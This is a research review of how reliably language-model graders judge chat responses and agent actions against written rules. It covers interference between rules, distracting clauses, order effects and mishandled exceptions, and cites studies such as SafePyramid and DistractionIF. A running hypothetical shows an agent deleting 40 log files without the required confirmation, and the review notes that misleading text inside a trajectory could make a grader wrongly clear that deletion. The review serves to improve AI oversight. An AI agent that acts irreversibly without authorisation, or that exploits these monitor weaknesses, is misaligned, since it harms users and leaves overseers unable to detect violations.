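It would be natural to conclude that each rule becomes harder to judge as the list grows, but the curves don't show that. As the previous section explained, the inconsistency rate collects errors across rules, so it can rise even if the chance of a changed verdict on any one rule stays constant. Suppose the 10% with two rules came from independent changes, equally likely on each rule. At the same rate per rule, 57 rules would give

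$$1-0.90^{57/2}\approx 95\%$$

The observed rates are well below that. One reason is that changed verdicts probably cluster in the same exchanges. Another is that a case counts as consistent if the grader finds at least one violation both ways, even if its verdicts on other rules change. The growth can occur even if a long list affects each rule no more than a short one does.

The HealthBench results for individual rules support the same conclusion. The rubric-interference study found that Qwen3-32B kept 89.5% of the verdicts it gave when grading each rule alone if the prompt contained two rules, 88.2% with four and 88.4% with eight. Adding one neighbouring rule therefore changed about a tenth of the verdicts, and adding six more barely increased that share. The share of conversations in which every verdict stayed the same fell from 79.6% with two rules to 35.0% with eight, mostly because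 each conversation had more verdicts that could change.

On ResearchQA, by contrast, more neighbours did seem to make the changes larger. Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its isolated scores by an average of 0.203 points with two rules, 0.335 with four and 0.362 with eight. The eight-rule figure needs some caution, because ResearchQA questions have at most eight rules and only those with all eight could contribute to it. The exact-match rates reported at that size are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests that the figure is based on 37 questions.

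If retrieved clauses behave like the HealthBench criteria, reducing $k$ from eight to two would do little to stabilise the verdict on the governing clause. It would mainly reduce the number of other verdicts that could go wrong, and retrieval might miss the governing clause altogether. If retrieved clauses behave like the ResearchQA criteria, a smaller $k$ would also help stabilise the governing clause's verdict.

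### Are the joint verdicts worse?

A changed verdict could be an improvement, but neither study has the human labels needed to check. Two older experiments tested both ways of judging against reference labels, and the joint verdicts were less accurate in both.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) tested two models, text-bison and text-unicorn, on moderating online content. Accuracy was 2% to 14% lower when four policies, with 40 clauses in total, shared a single prompt than when each policy had its own. The largest drop was for the policy on election misinformation, which came last in the shared prompt. This is consistent with the effect of order in the newer study, but the paper tested only one arrangement, so the effect of the policy's position can't be separated from that of its subject.

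*SGM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) tested seven open models on scoring chat responses against 17 specifications, either one at a time or all at once. The specifications covered topics such as safety, religion, diet and medical advice. The measure was the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen compliant response above a randomly chosen violating one, so 0.5 is chance. All seven models did worse when they scored all the specifications at once. Qwen-2.5-72B fell only from 0.91 to 0.86, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.87 to 0.66.

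The comparison is slightly biased against joint scoring. A panel of language models produced the reference scores, and each model apparently had the scoring guide for only one specification at a time. If judging specifications in isolation introduces errors, the reference scores probably contain some of them. The models in both experiments are also at least a generation old.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates two open-weight models that OpenAI trained to label content under whatever policy the prompt contains. One test gives a model several policies at once and counts a case as passed only if the model's labels are correct under every policy. On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, GPT-5 Thinking 43.2% and an internal OpenAI model 52.2%. These scores alone don't show whether a model would label the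 same content differently if it were given each policy separately.

The report doesn't give scores for individual policies, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from reading them together. It also doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were seven, a model that was right 90% of the time on each would pass only 48% of cases, even with no interference between policies.

### Why the verdict might change

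The rubric-interference study suggests that a model's analysis of one rule influences its analysis of the next. When a language model produces a word, a mechanism called attention determines how heavily it draws on each part of the preceding text. The study measured this for Qwen3-14B as it worked through ResearchQA checklists. While writing about one rule, the model gave 62.3% of its attention to what it had already written about that rule, and an average of 3.9% to its analysis of each of the other rules. While writing its second analysis, it gave 16.8% to the first.

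After training meant to reduce interference, the average share of attention on other rules' analyses fell to 1.4%, and the verdicts became more consistent. This fits the leakage explanation, but the evidence is thin. It comes from ten samples and one model. The trained model also wrote longer analyses, 764 tokens (word fragments) per answer instead of 480, and a longer analysis would attract a larger share of attention anyway. High attention to a passage also doesn't show that the passage changed the verdict.

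Leakage between analyses doesn't explain the FLASK example well either. Comprehension was the first criterion on the list, so when its score rose from 3 to 4, the grader hadn't yet analysed the other criteria. Only their wording, further up in the prompt, could have affected the score. If leakage were the main cause, rules at the top of the list should keep the verdicts they got in isolation more often than rules at the bottom. That would be easy to check, but neither study reports changes by position.

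Graders may also skip rules. Liao and colleagues saw this when they asked graders whether a response broke any of the 57 rules. Gemma usually examined the rules that looked most likely to have been broken. Olmo and GPT-OSS tended to go through the whole list, but sometimes focused on one rule and neglected the rest. Muse-Glimmer seemed to pick rules at random. These are the researchers' impressions from reading the graders' reasoning, and for the two closed models they had only summaries of it.

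Literally skipping rules can't explain the main results, because the prompt that produced them required a verdict on every rule. That requirement also didn't reliably reduce inconsistency. Compared with the simple question, it lowered GPT-OSS's inconsistency rate from 62.8% to 47.2%, left Gemma's at 72.0%, and raised Muse-Glimmer's from 44.2% to 50.2%.

A grader can still give a verdict on every rule without reasoning much about most of them. Gemma's reasoning about the full ruleset averaged about 1,600 tokens, or 28 per rule, which is roughly one sentence. In one exchange, a passenger who has been drinking asks whether to take over driving from her drunker husband, and the response tells her to do so. When GPT-OSS had only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, its reasoning went back and forth at length before it found a violation. With the full ruleset, it dismissed the rule in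 two short sentences, saying the response encouraged safe behaviour.

But brevity doesn't explain every changed verdict. When Gemma judged a response about multi-day fasting against only the rule on regulated advice, it found a violation. When it judged the same response against all 57 rules, it found no violation of that rule, then returned to the rule twice and reached the same verdict both times.

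Liao and colleagues favour the explanation that graders silently weigh the rules against each other, as if the ruleset had an unwritten ranking. Some of the reasoning fits this explanation. One user asks whether it is safe to drive three and a half hours after four drinks, and the response says that it is likely legal but advises caution. When judging it with the full ruleset, Claude Haiku 5.5 considered the rules on regulated advice and illegal activity together and cleared the response partly because it seemed "harm-reducing overall", although neither rule makes an exception for such advice.

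In another exchange, GPT-OSS appears to have used the wording of one rule to decide whether a response broke a different one. A student wanted help aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft, and the response warned strongly against it but included technical detail. GPT-OSS was grading the response against the rule "Don't provide information hazards". With the full ruleset, it recited the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, noted that the response discouraged the act, and concluded that there was no information hazard. But a response can discourage an act and still explain how to do it, so following the rule on encouragement doesn't guarantee following the rule on information hazards.

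These cases show that a grader can silently weigh rules against each other, but they don't show how often this happens. Liao and colleagues chose them to illustrate leniency, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. Writing a ranking into the ruleset reduced inconsistency for three graders but increased it for two, although it ought to help if an unwritten ranking is the problem. Neither study ran a more direct test, which would add one neighbour at a time and compare a rule that competes with the target against a rule of the same length that doesn't.

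All three explanations assume that a verdict on a rule read alone is sound and that the joint prompt distorts it. But some of the shift might occur because the grader is too strict when it reads a rule alone. A grader given only one rule may infer that the rule is relevant to the case. There is slight evidence of this in Muse-Glimmer's reasoning about a response on sending light signals to an aircraft. The reasoning was undecided on whether the response broke the rule on applicable laws. It then included a remark that the ruleset contained only that rule, and a little later it reached "yes".

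Isolated graders also filled gaps in the one-line rules with material from elsewhere. In the drunk-driving exchange, the only rule in the isolated prompt was "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior". GPT-OSS supported its verdict by quoting a policy sentence that specifically prohibits advice to drive while impaired, but the ruleset contained no such sentence.

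## How much do irrelevant clauses distract a grader?

When retrieval copies several clauses into a grader's prompt, many of them won't apply to the case. Most of what researchers know about the effect of irrelevant text comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a large collection. In that setting, an irrelevant passage does the most damage when it contains something that looks like an answer. Researchers have run fewer tests with irrelevant rules, and the results range from almost no effect to changes in about 30% of verdicts.

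### Which passages distract a model

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading an irrelevant passage is. They gave a model a question $q$ and one passage $p$ that did not contain the answer, and told it to answer from the passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

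A score of 0 means the model always identifies the passage as useless, and 1 means it never does. A model might also ignore the instruction and answer from memory. That should raise the scores of all passages for a question about equally, so the researchers use the measure to rank passages for the same question.

They then placed an irrelevant passage next to one that contained the answer, and tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A weak distractor (a score below 0.2) lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.4 percentage points. A hard one (above 0.8) lowered it by roughly 6 to 11 points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. These are 2024 models, and current ones are probably harder to distract.

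One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard distractor described the idea that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but Falcon-3-3B still gave that film as its answer. The model answered correctly when the distractor was a weak one about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

Both distractors are about Willie Nelson's songs in films, but only the first connects this song to a film. Likewise, among the passages that the researchers generated for the experiment, those that only discussed a related topic distracted models least, and those that contained a wrong answer with a disclaimer distracted them most. A random passage probably distracts models even less than one on a related topic, because it seldom contains anything they could mistake for an answer.

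*Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) found that random documents could even help. Adding 15 random Wikipedia documents to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 18.66% to 25.30%. But when the prompt contained the right document, adding a single related distractor cut the same model's accuracy from 56.42% to 42.83%. Llama 2 is a 2023 model, so its gain from random documents is no reason to pad a grader's prompt now.

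Retrieval tends to select the irrelevant passages that distract a model most. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher an irrelevant passage ranked, the more it distracted the model. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that ranks high after both steps looks very much like an answer, which is probably why it misleads the answering model. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one hard distractor among the top ten results for more than 60% of questions. Low-ranked passages had almost no distracting effect.

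If clauses behave like passages, lowering $k$ removes the least harmful neighbours first. In the log example, it would also remove the confirmation clause before it removed the unmet exception.

### Does the order matter?

Language models weight text differently depending on its position in the prompt, which researchers call positional bias. In a controlled test, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 82.7% of questions correctly when the passage came last and 79.0% when it came second. Position affected hard distractors in the same way, with a distracting effect of 36–44% at the beginning or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle.

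With real search results, the position bias nearly vanished. The researchers arranged the top five passages in retrieval order, in reverse, at random, and in two orders based on which positions the model favours. None of the other orders did significantly better or worse than random. The researchers suggest this is because relevant passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so moving the top results into a favoured position helps both.

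This result concerns average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual verdicts, as the total score did in the FLASK example. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) shuffled the list of policies against which four models judged text (not agents' tool calls). Qwen3-4B's accuracy in thinking mode barely moved, from 77.3% to 77.7%, but its verdicts on the same text were consistent only 89% of the time. The other three models were less consistent, and their accuracy moved more. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for judging text against supplied policies, lost 7.4 points, while GuardReasoner-3B gained more than six.

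### Rules from unrelated conversations

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* tests the effect of noise by adding irrelevant rules to a checklist for grading a chat response. At a noise ratio of 40%, Qwen3-32B kept all its original verdicts in only 42% of medical conversations, 20% of scientific questions and 43% of general instruction-following tasks.

For single rules, the damage looks smaller, and it closely matches the effect of reordering from the previous section:

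| Dataset | Same verdict after adding unrelated rules | Same verdict after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical) | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| ResearchQA (scientific) | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| FLASK (general) | 69.4% | 70.3% |

Adding unrelated rules did not change noticeably more verdicts than reordering the same rules did, which suggests that the grader was not applying the unrelated rules to the response. More likely, many of these verdicts, especially scores on a five-point scale, lie close to a boundary, and almost any change to the prompt pushes some of them across. The study also describes the unrelated rules as appended to the list. If they came last, the grader reached its verdicts on the original rules before it had analysed any of the new ones.

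Adding a neutral text of the same length that contains no rules would test this explanation, but the study does not include this simple control. If the neutral text changed as many verdicts, the cause would be the grader's general sensitivity to its prompt, and removing irrelevant clauses would do little to reduce it.

A grader can still label most cases correctly when given a long list of mostly inapplicable rules. The 8-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard*, a model trained to apply user-defined policies, labelled 88.4% of cases correctly when the policy had 51 to 100 rules, and named exactly the right set of violated rules in 77.2%. However, its short and long policies were tested on different cases, so comparing the results can't show how much the extra rules lowered accuracy.

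### Irrelevant rules in a logic puzzle

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested distraction with unambiguous rules. Each prompt contained a four-step chain ("If A then B", "If B then C" and so on), the fact that A holds, and the question whether the last item is true. The researchers mixed in up to 128 rules about other items and gave every item a nonsense name, so that models could not rely on familiar patterns. They gave 16 open-weight models 20 such puzzles at each number of distractors.

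Nine of the 16 models never scored below 95%, and several, including gpt-oss:20b and Gemma 3 27B, still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, but that is 13 of 20 puzzles, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Neither larger size nor training for reasoning reliably prevented a drop in accuracy.

The correct answer to every one of these puzzles was "True", so a model could score 100% by always answering "True", without reading a single rule. Another part of the study suggests that some models do nearly that. The researchers added a rule that contradicted a step in the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All seven models without special training for reasoning scored at or near zero, usually because they followed the chain and answered "True". The prompt never told them to answer "Indeterminate" when rules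 conflicted, so these scores probably exaggerate their failure to notice contradictions. Still, their perfect scores with distractors are weak evidence that they picked out the right rules.

The result for gpt-oss:20b is more convincing. It still made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, and it wasn't just answering "True" every time, since it answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of the contradictory puzzles.

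### Text that looks like an instruction

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents *DistractionIF*, a benchmark whose distractors look like instructions. A model receives a text and one task, for example to translate it. The text contains three stray remarks of the kind people leave in working documents, such as a note to output the result as JSON. The model should translate these remarks along with the rest of the text. It passes only if it does the task correctly, keeps the format and obeys none of the three remarks.

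Larger models did worse. Without thinking mode, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Thinking mode lowered the scores of ordinary Qwen3 models up to about 32 billion parameters, but it raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), including the 235-billion model. The researchers think larger models are more inclined to look for hidden intentions in a text and so treat a stray remark as a request.

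In support, they measured how surprising bad responses were to each model, relative to good ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one, which suggests that obeying the remarks comes more naturally to larger models. But Qwen3-235B wrote all the bad responses, so they may be less surprising to larger Qwen3 models simply because the style resembles those models' own.

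For a grader, the closest equivalent is misleading text inside the trajectory. One of the deleted log files might contain the line "old entries can go", and a grader might wrongly accept it as the user's authorisation. A retrieved clause is different because it is a real rule that the grader is supposed to take seriously. The grader has to decide whether the rule applies to this action, which *DistractionIF* doesn't test. Its inverse scaling trend is therefore a reason to check whether larger graders over-apply clauses, but it isn't evidence that they do.

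### A wrong answer and a different standard

Distracting passages and distractor clauses also cause different kinds of error. If a model repeats a wrong answer from a distracting passage, such as "*Smokey and the Bandit II*", a reader can trace the mistake to that passage. A distractor clause instead gives the grader a different standard for judging the action. The grader still answers "violation" or "no violation", and because either standard could lead to either answer, a reader can't tell from the answer alone which standard the grader applied.

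Suppose retrieval adds this near-miss clause to the log case: "Never delete log files that record an open security incident." The 40 files are ordinary logs and no incident is open, so the clause doesn't apply. The agent still deleted them without asking, and the correct verdict is still "violation". A grader could misuse the new clause in two ways:

- It could overlook the condition and read the clause as a ban on deleting logs. It would then return "violation", which is the correct verdict for the wrong reason.
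- It could read the clause correctly but treat it as the only test that the deletion has to pass. Since no incident is open, it would return "no violation", which is wrong.

Only the second mistake causes a flip. To catch the first, a developer needs a matching case in which the agent asked and the user agreed. The correct verdict is then "no violation", but a grader that treats the specification as banning log deletion will still flag the agent. Graders make this mistake with chat responses. In *SafePyramid* (2026), GPT-5.5 applied a rule about *exact* deletion deadlines to a vague remark about deleting data.

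The clause on file sizes leaves less room for confusion. It has nothing to do with whether an agent may delete something, so a grader is unlikely to judge the deletion by it. But it could still obscure the verdict. Suppose the agent's final message said it had freed 2 GB, which breaks the clause because sizes must be given in megabytes. A grader that gives a single verdict on the whole trajectory could return "violation" because of the units while seeing nothing wrong with the deletion, and its answer would look correct. Asking for a separate verdict on each clause removes this ambiguity.

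Because some errors give the right verdict, flip rates can underestimate how often a grader uses the wrong standard. Let $s$ be the share of cases in which it applies the distractor's standard instead of the governing clause's, and $m$ the share of those cases in which both standards lead to the same verdict. Then

$$\text{flips}=s\,(1-m)$$

If agents comply with each of two standards 90% of the time, independently, the verdicts under the two standards agree in 82% of cases. A grader that used the wrong standard in 10% of cases would then flip only 1.8% of its verdicts, which could easily be too few to distinguish from the jitter.

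*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between an AI-built answer key and human readers who decided whether applications met a set of regulations. The outcomes matched in 42 of 60 cases, but 36 of those matches were based on different clauses, which a comparison of outcomes alone would have missed. The key used only one rule per case, so distraction didn't cause the mismatch.

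### Stable graders that do not read the rule

The measure of Amiraz and colleagues has a natural counterpart for clauses. Give the grader a trajectory $t$ and a single distractor clause $c$, allow it to answer "does not apply", and compute

$$\text{DE}_t(c)=1-p(\text{does not apply}\mid t,c)$$

The extra answer is needed because "no violation" could also mean that the clause applies and the agent complied with it. For the deletion, the file-size clause should score near 0, and the incident clause should probably score higher. Developers could use these scores to find the clauses most likely to distract the grader before running a more expensive test that includes the governing clause.

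Li and colleagues ran a related test on text moderation. For texts that violated a policy, they removed only the violated rules from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The verdict changed to "safe" in 82% of cases for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, 64% for the same model without thinking, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. When they removed the entire list, these models called nearly everything safe. The remaining rules therefore seem to have prompted the models to flag texts that none of those rules prohibited.

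Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, repeated the test on LPG-4B, the model Li and colleagues built to tie its verdicts to specific rules. They used 200 written scenarios that broke a regulation, each presented with the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG-4B flagged 182 of them. Adding more irrelevant rules changed only 2.7% of those verdicts, which by itself would suggest that irrelevant rules hardly distract the grader.

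But the verdicts were nearly as stable when they should have changed. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with a version that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% of verdicts changed. Deleting the violated rule changed 44.5%, whether or not the irrelevant rules stayed in the prompt. LPG-4B cited the right rule in 91–95% of its answers, yet its verdict hardly depended on what the rule said. So asking a grader to cite the clause it used is not enough to show which standard it applied.

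The same failure can occur with agents' actions. In one *Jev-Guard* (2026) test, an agent requested a data-retention period of 90 days, which the policy allowed. The researchers then lowered the limit to 30 days, but the verdict stayed "compliant". The same thing happened in all six test cases of this type.

Graders that reason before answering may read rules much better than these fast models. Sadhu and colleagues built groups of four cases from two rules and two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone revealed the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to give its verdict in a single word, it got no group entirely right. When it could reason step by step, it got all four cases right in about three-quarters of the groups, though this version was tested on only 40 of the 200 groups.

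The study also found that, on another benchmark, LPG-4B separated violations from compliant conversations much better with no policy than with the correct one. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the policy text pushed part of the conversation out of the model's 1,024-token input. Current graders accept much longer inputs, but a long trajectory plus many irrelevant clauses could still exceed a limit the developer set to save money.

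### Why vague clauses may be more vulnerable

The logic puzzles leave out much of what makes a near-miss clause misleading. Their irrelevant rules share no words with the chain, so a model can discard them by comparing labels. *QMFOL* (2026), another logic benchmark, creates some distractors by copying a relevant rule and changing one of its terms. These are closer to what retrieval produces, but every rule in the benchmark still either fits the facts or doesn't.

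Clauses in a specification often involve matters of degree. A grader has to decide whether a deletion "cannot be undone" when an expert might recover the files, or whether a question to the user is "needless". Other clauses in the prompt can affect these judgements. For example, a grader might infer from the clause on security incidents that the developer wants to protect only those logs and doesn't mind losing the rest. That inference is wrong because the confirmation clause covers *any* action that cannot be undone, though lawyers sometimes interpret statutes this way, on the principle that naming one thing excludes others.

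The puzzles may be harder than real cases in one respect, because nonsense words give a model no hint about the subject, whereas a grader can quickly dismiss a clause on baggage fees. But retrieval seldom selects a clause that is so obviously irrelevant, so this advantage matters little.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) offers some evidence from law about rules with similar wording. It tested whether GPT-5.2 could identify the applicable statutes within groups of easily confused ones. When a group was relevant to the case, the model was completely right 58.6% of the time. It left out an applicable statute in 39.4% of cases and chose a similar but wrong one in 6.4%. The experiment didn't compare the same case with and without the similar statutes, so those statutes may not have caused the omissions. If graders make errors in the same proportions, then when a near-miss clause is present, they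 would miss a violation of the governing clause more often than they would cite the wrong rule.

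## Do graders apply exceptions, conditions and conflicting clauses correctly?

A grader has to ignore near-miss clauses like the one on security incidents, but it can't ignore every neighbouring clause, because exceptions and conditions are supposed to change the verdict. On chat conversations, graders often get these cases wrong. A common mistake is to apply an exception when the facts meet only part of its condition. When clauses conflict directly, telling graders which one ranks higher makes some of them more consistent and others less.

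### Reading the rules as a whole

Lawyers are used to the idea that a rule's neighbours affect its meaning. Liao and colleagues cite two canons, or principles of interpretation, from American law. Under the whole-text canon, a judge reads a provision as part of the entire text, and under the harmonious-reading canon, the judge prefers an interpretation that makes the provisions compatible. In the log case, the confirmation clause and the clause against needless questions seem to conflict, but they are compatible if a question about permanently deleting 40 files is never needless.

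Liao and colleagues reply that the law handles such interactions openly. A statute may state its own exceptions, and a fixed hierarchy settles many conflicts, as when the US Constitution gives federal law priority over state law. A grader can resolve these interactions without showing that it has done so, and a developer who wrote a rule as an absolute prohibition may never notice that neighbouring clauses have weakened it. Liao and colleagues therefore want developers to state in the ruleset how rules interact, though they acknowledge that some people would rather leave this to the model.

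Statutes often don't state how their provisions interact, which is why judges need canons. The bigger difference between judges and graders is that higher courts can review a judge's interpretation, and earlier rulings bind later ones. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable safeguards in the methods that developers use to train models on written principles. Without such safeguards, nothing requires a grader to read an exception the same way each time.

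He and colleagues also found plenty of disagreement when graders judged rules without neighbouring clauses. They gave five open-weight models one rule at a time, adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, and asked whether responses in real chat conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Telling all the models to use the same legal reading strategy generally reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, but no strategy helped with every rule.

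Without such instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly. A broad reading makes a grader stricter when the clause is a prohibition but more lenient when it is an exception. The experiment included no separate exception clauses, so it can't show whether graders read those broadly too.

### The correct verdicts in the log case

The agent deletes the 40 files in every case. Under the invented specification, the correct verdict depends on whether the user authorised the deletion in the retention settings, whether a colleague owns the folder, and whom the agent asked.

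| Clauses that apply | Agent asked nobody | Only the user agreed | User and folder's owner agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing clause only (private folder, no authorisation) | Violation | No violation | Same person |
| Governing and conditional (shared folder, no authorisation) | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| Governing and exception (private folder, authorised) | No violation | No violation | Same person |
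| All three (shared folder, authorised) | Unclear | Unclear | No violation |

The unclear cases arise because the exception begins "Skip confirmation" without specifying whose confirmation. Read literally, it removes both. But the user's settings can hardly waive a colleague's right to be asked, so someone who reads the clauses together would probably still require the owner's agreement. A grader that returned either verdict would be filling a gap in the document, and the best answer is that the text doesn't settle the case.

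Adding the sentence "Advance authorisation does not replace the owner's confirmation" would close the gap. Liao and colleagues recommend this kind of drafting, which is easy with three clauses. It is harder with their 57-rule version of the Model Spec, which contains 1,596 pairs of rules, because someone has to find the minority that interact.

The table also doesn't show which clause the agent broke. If the user agreed and the owner didn't, a grader could cite the conditional clause, or it could cite the governing clause because the condition had raised that clause's standard. The difference doesn't matter to a developer who only needs to know whether the deletion was allowed, but it can change scores on a benchmark that compares lists of violated rules.

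### Exceptions and conditions in SafePyramid

The *SafePyramid* benchmark contains 1,000 multi-turn chat conversations (no tool calls) from ten domains, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, making 3,000 in all. The grader has to list exactly the rules the chatbot violated.

The first level has about 16 rules per policy, and the grader can judge each one independently. About half are decisive rules, meaning the conversation contains enough evidence to judge them either way, and the rest are distractors on the same topic. The second level adds exceptions and conditional rules, for a total of about 29. The third has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory framework so that a grader can't rely on what it learned in training about, say, privacy law.

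In one conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. The chatbot's answers violate six rules of the first-level policy. The second-level policy keeps the same rules, but the list of violations changes considerably:

- Exceptions waive three of the six rules and put other requirements in their place. The chatbot meets one of these requirements and fails two, so two exception rules join the list.
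- Conditional rules raise the standard for two rules that the chatbot had followed. It had given a code snippet along with advice to consult a professional, which was enough at the first level. Because the user mentioned tight deadlines, it now also had to warn of legal penalties, and it didn't.
- The other three violations remain, although each has an exception that looks relevant. The user says that a colleague suggested sharing recordings with outside firms, for instance, but the exception also requires the user to quote an official legal memo or compliance sign-off from that colleague.

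A grader that stops reading the last exception at the word "colleague" will waive a rule that still applies.

Even the answer key is debatable here. Another exception requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's claim of authority needs independent legal verification. The chatbot wrote that "authority claims like that need verification", but the key marks the warning as missing, presumably because the remark wasn't specific enough. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with over 90% of those they reviewed. Each policy has so many rules that if one label in a hundred were wrong, about a quarter of the second-level answer keys would contain a mistake, and a perfect grader could match only the remaining three-quarters.

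### How much of the drop comes from the exceptions?

The scores below are for graders that read the full policy at once. (*SafePyramid* also has a version that asks about one rule at a time.) GPT-5.5 found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. *SafePyramid* attributes the first drop to exceptions and conditions, but the policies also become longer, which lowers exact match by itself. If GPT-5.5 were as accurate on each rule at the second level as at the first, and its errors were independent, its score would be

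$$0.540^{28.7/16.1}\approx 33\%$$

which is slightly below what it achieved. The table makes the same calculation for three other models.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Predicted from length | Invented framework | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 33% | 12.9% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 38% | 13.7% | 33% |
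| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 20% | 13.1% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 18% | 0.2% | 14% |

For GPT-5.5, length alone could account for the whole drop at the second level. Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse than its length-based prediction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better. The specialised policy model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, nearly always failed once rules depended on each other. At the third level, length explains much less of the drop for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the invented vocabulary, or applying exceptions and conditions written in it, also lowered their scores. All four were leading models at the time, but newer ones have since replaced them in at least some uses, and current scores are probably higher.

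Some rules are harder than others, but the calculation treats them all as equally hard. In the sample policy, a failed condition counts as a violation of the base rule, so the conditional rules never belong on the list. A grader that applies this correctly easily gets about seven extra rules right, which could hide lower accuracy on the exceptions. Determining whether exceptions are hard requires looking at which rules the graders got wrong.

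### Which rules graders get wrong

At the first level, decisive rules often accounted for more than 90% of a model's errors, even though distractors slightly outnumbered them. A typical mistake was to match a keyword without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim that it had only attributed to someone else or had denied.

Graders rarely list a distractor as violated, but the error counts don't establish that distractors do little harm. If a distractor leads a grader to misjudge a decisive rule, *SafePyramid* counts the error under the decisive rule. Measuring this kind of interference would require grading the same conversations again without the distractors.

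At the second level, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models. The researchers analysed individual cases and found that graders commonly applied exceptions too readily. A grader noticed one phrase that fitted the exception and missed other facts that ruled it out. It then either wrongly waived the base rule or reported a violation of an exception that was never in force. In the log case, a grader would make the same mistake if it took "clean up old logs" as advance authorisation without checking the retention settings. A habit of reading rules broadly would also produce this mistake, though nobody has tested the connection.

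Conditional rules caused more of the errors at the third level, especially for weaker models. In one case, GPT-5.5 applied a type of condition correctly at the second level but failed when the same type appeared in invented terms. It listed the conditional rules as violated instead of the base rules whose standards they raised. In the log case, that would mean naming the shared-folder clause instead of the confirmation clause. The developer would still learn that the agent should have asked the owner. Some of the third-level failures may therefore be errors in naming the violated rule rather than in judging the behaviour, but *SafePyramid* doesn't report how many.

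More reasoning helped mainly where rules depended on each other. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting improved a score that gives credit for near matches by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third, but changed it little at the first. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked through 300 cases per level in Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out a task in many steps, its exact-match score rose from 33.3% to 41.1% at the second level and hardly changed at the first (58.3% and 58.6%). Part of the difficulty with exceptions is therefore that graders check too little before they answer.

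### Several policies in one request

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, studied how organisations' chatbots handle requests that fall under several policies. For example, a food company's chatbot may describe its products but not give personalised medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks what to have for lunch, the chatbot should give the nutrition facts but decline to recommend a meal, so refusing altogether and answering in full are both wrong.

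The researchers generated policies for 30 fictional companies and wrote 900 such requests. Nine models, each acting as the companies' chatbot, mishandled 33.1% of them. The researchers also split each request into versions that involved only one of its policies and tested five of the models on these. Those models had error rates of 2% to 4% on the split versions, compared with 16% to 49% on the combined requests. The error rate was only 1.33% on requests that involved several policies that did not interact, so the number of policies does not explain why the combined requests were hard.

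The contrast partly reflects how the requests were generated. The instructions were to make each policy easy to follow in isolation and to tempt the chatbot into satisfying one policy at the expense of another. However, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,000 exchanges from a company's deployed chatbots, where nobody had designed the requests to cause failures. People labelled 29.0% of the responses as wrong when several policies applied and 9.4% when one did, though the requests involving several policies may also have been harder in other ways.

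These figures measure how well chatbots write good responses, which is a different task from recognising bad ones. More direct evidence on graders comes from 200 responses that people had labelled, 115 of them as errors. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses twice. The first time, it read the company's full set of policies, usually around 29 rules. It caught only 30 of the 115 errors and agreed with the human labels 56.5% of the time. A grader that called every response an error would have agreed slightly more often.

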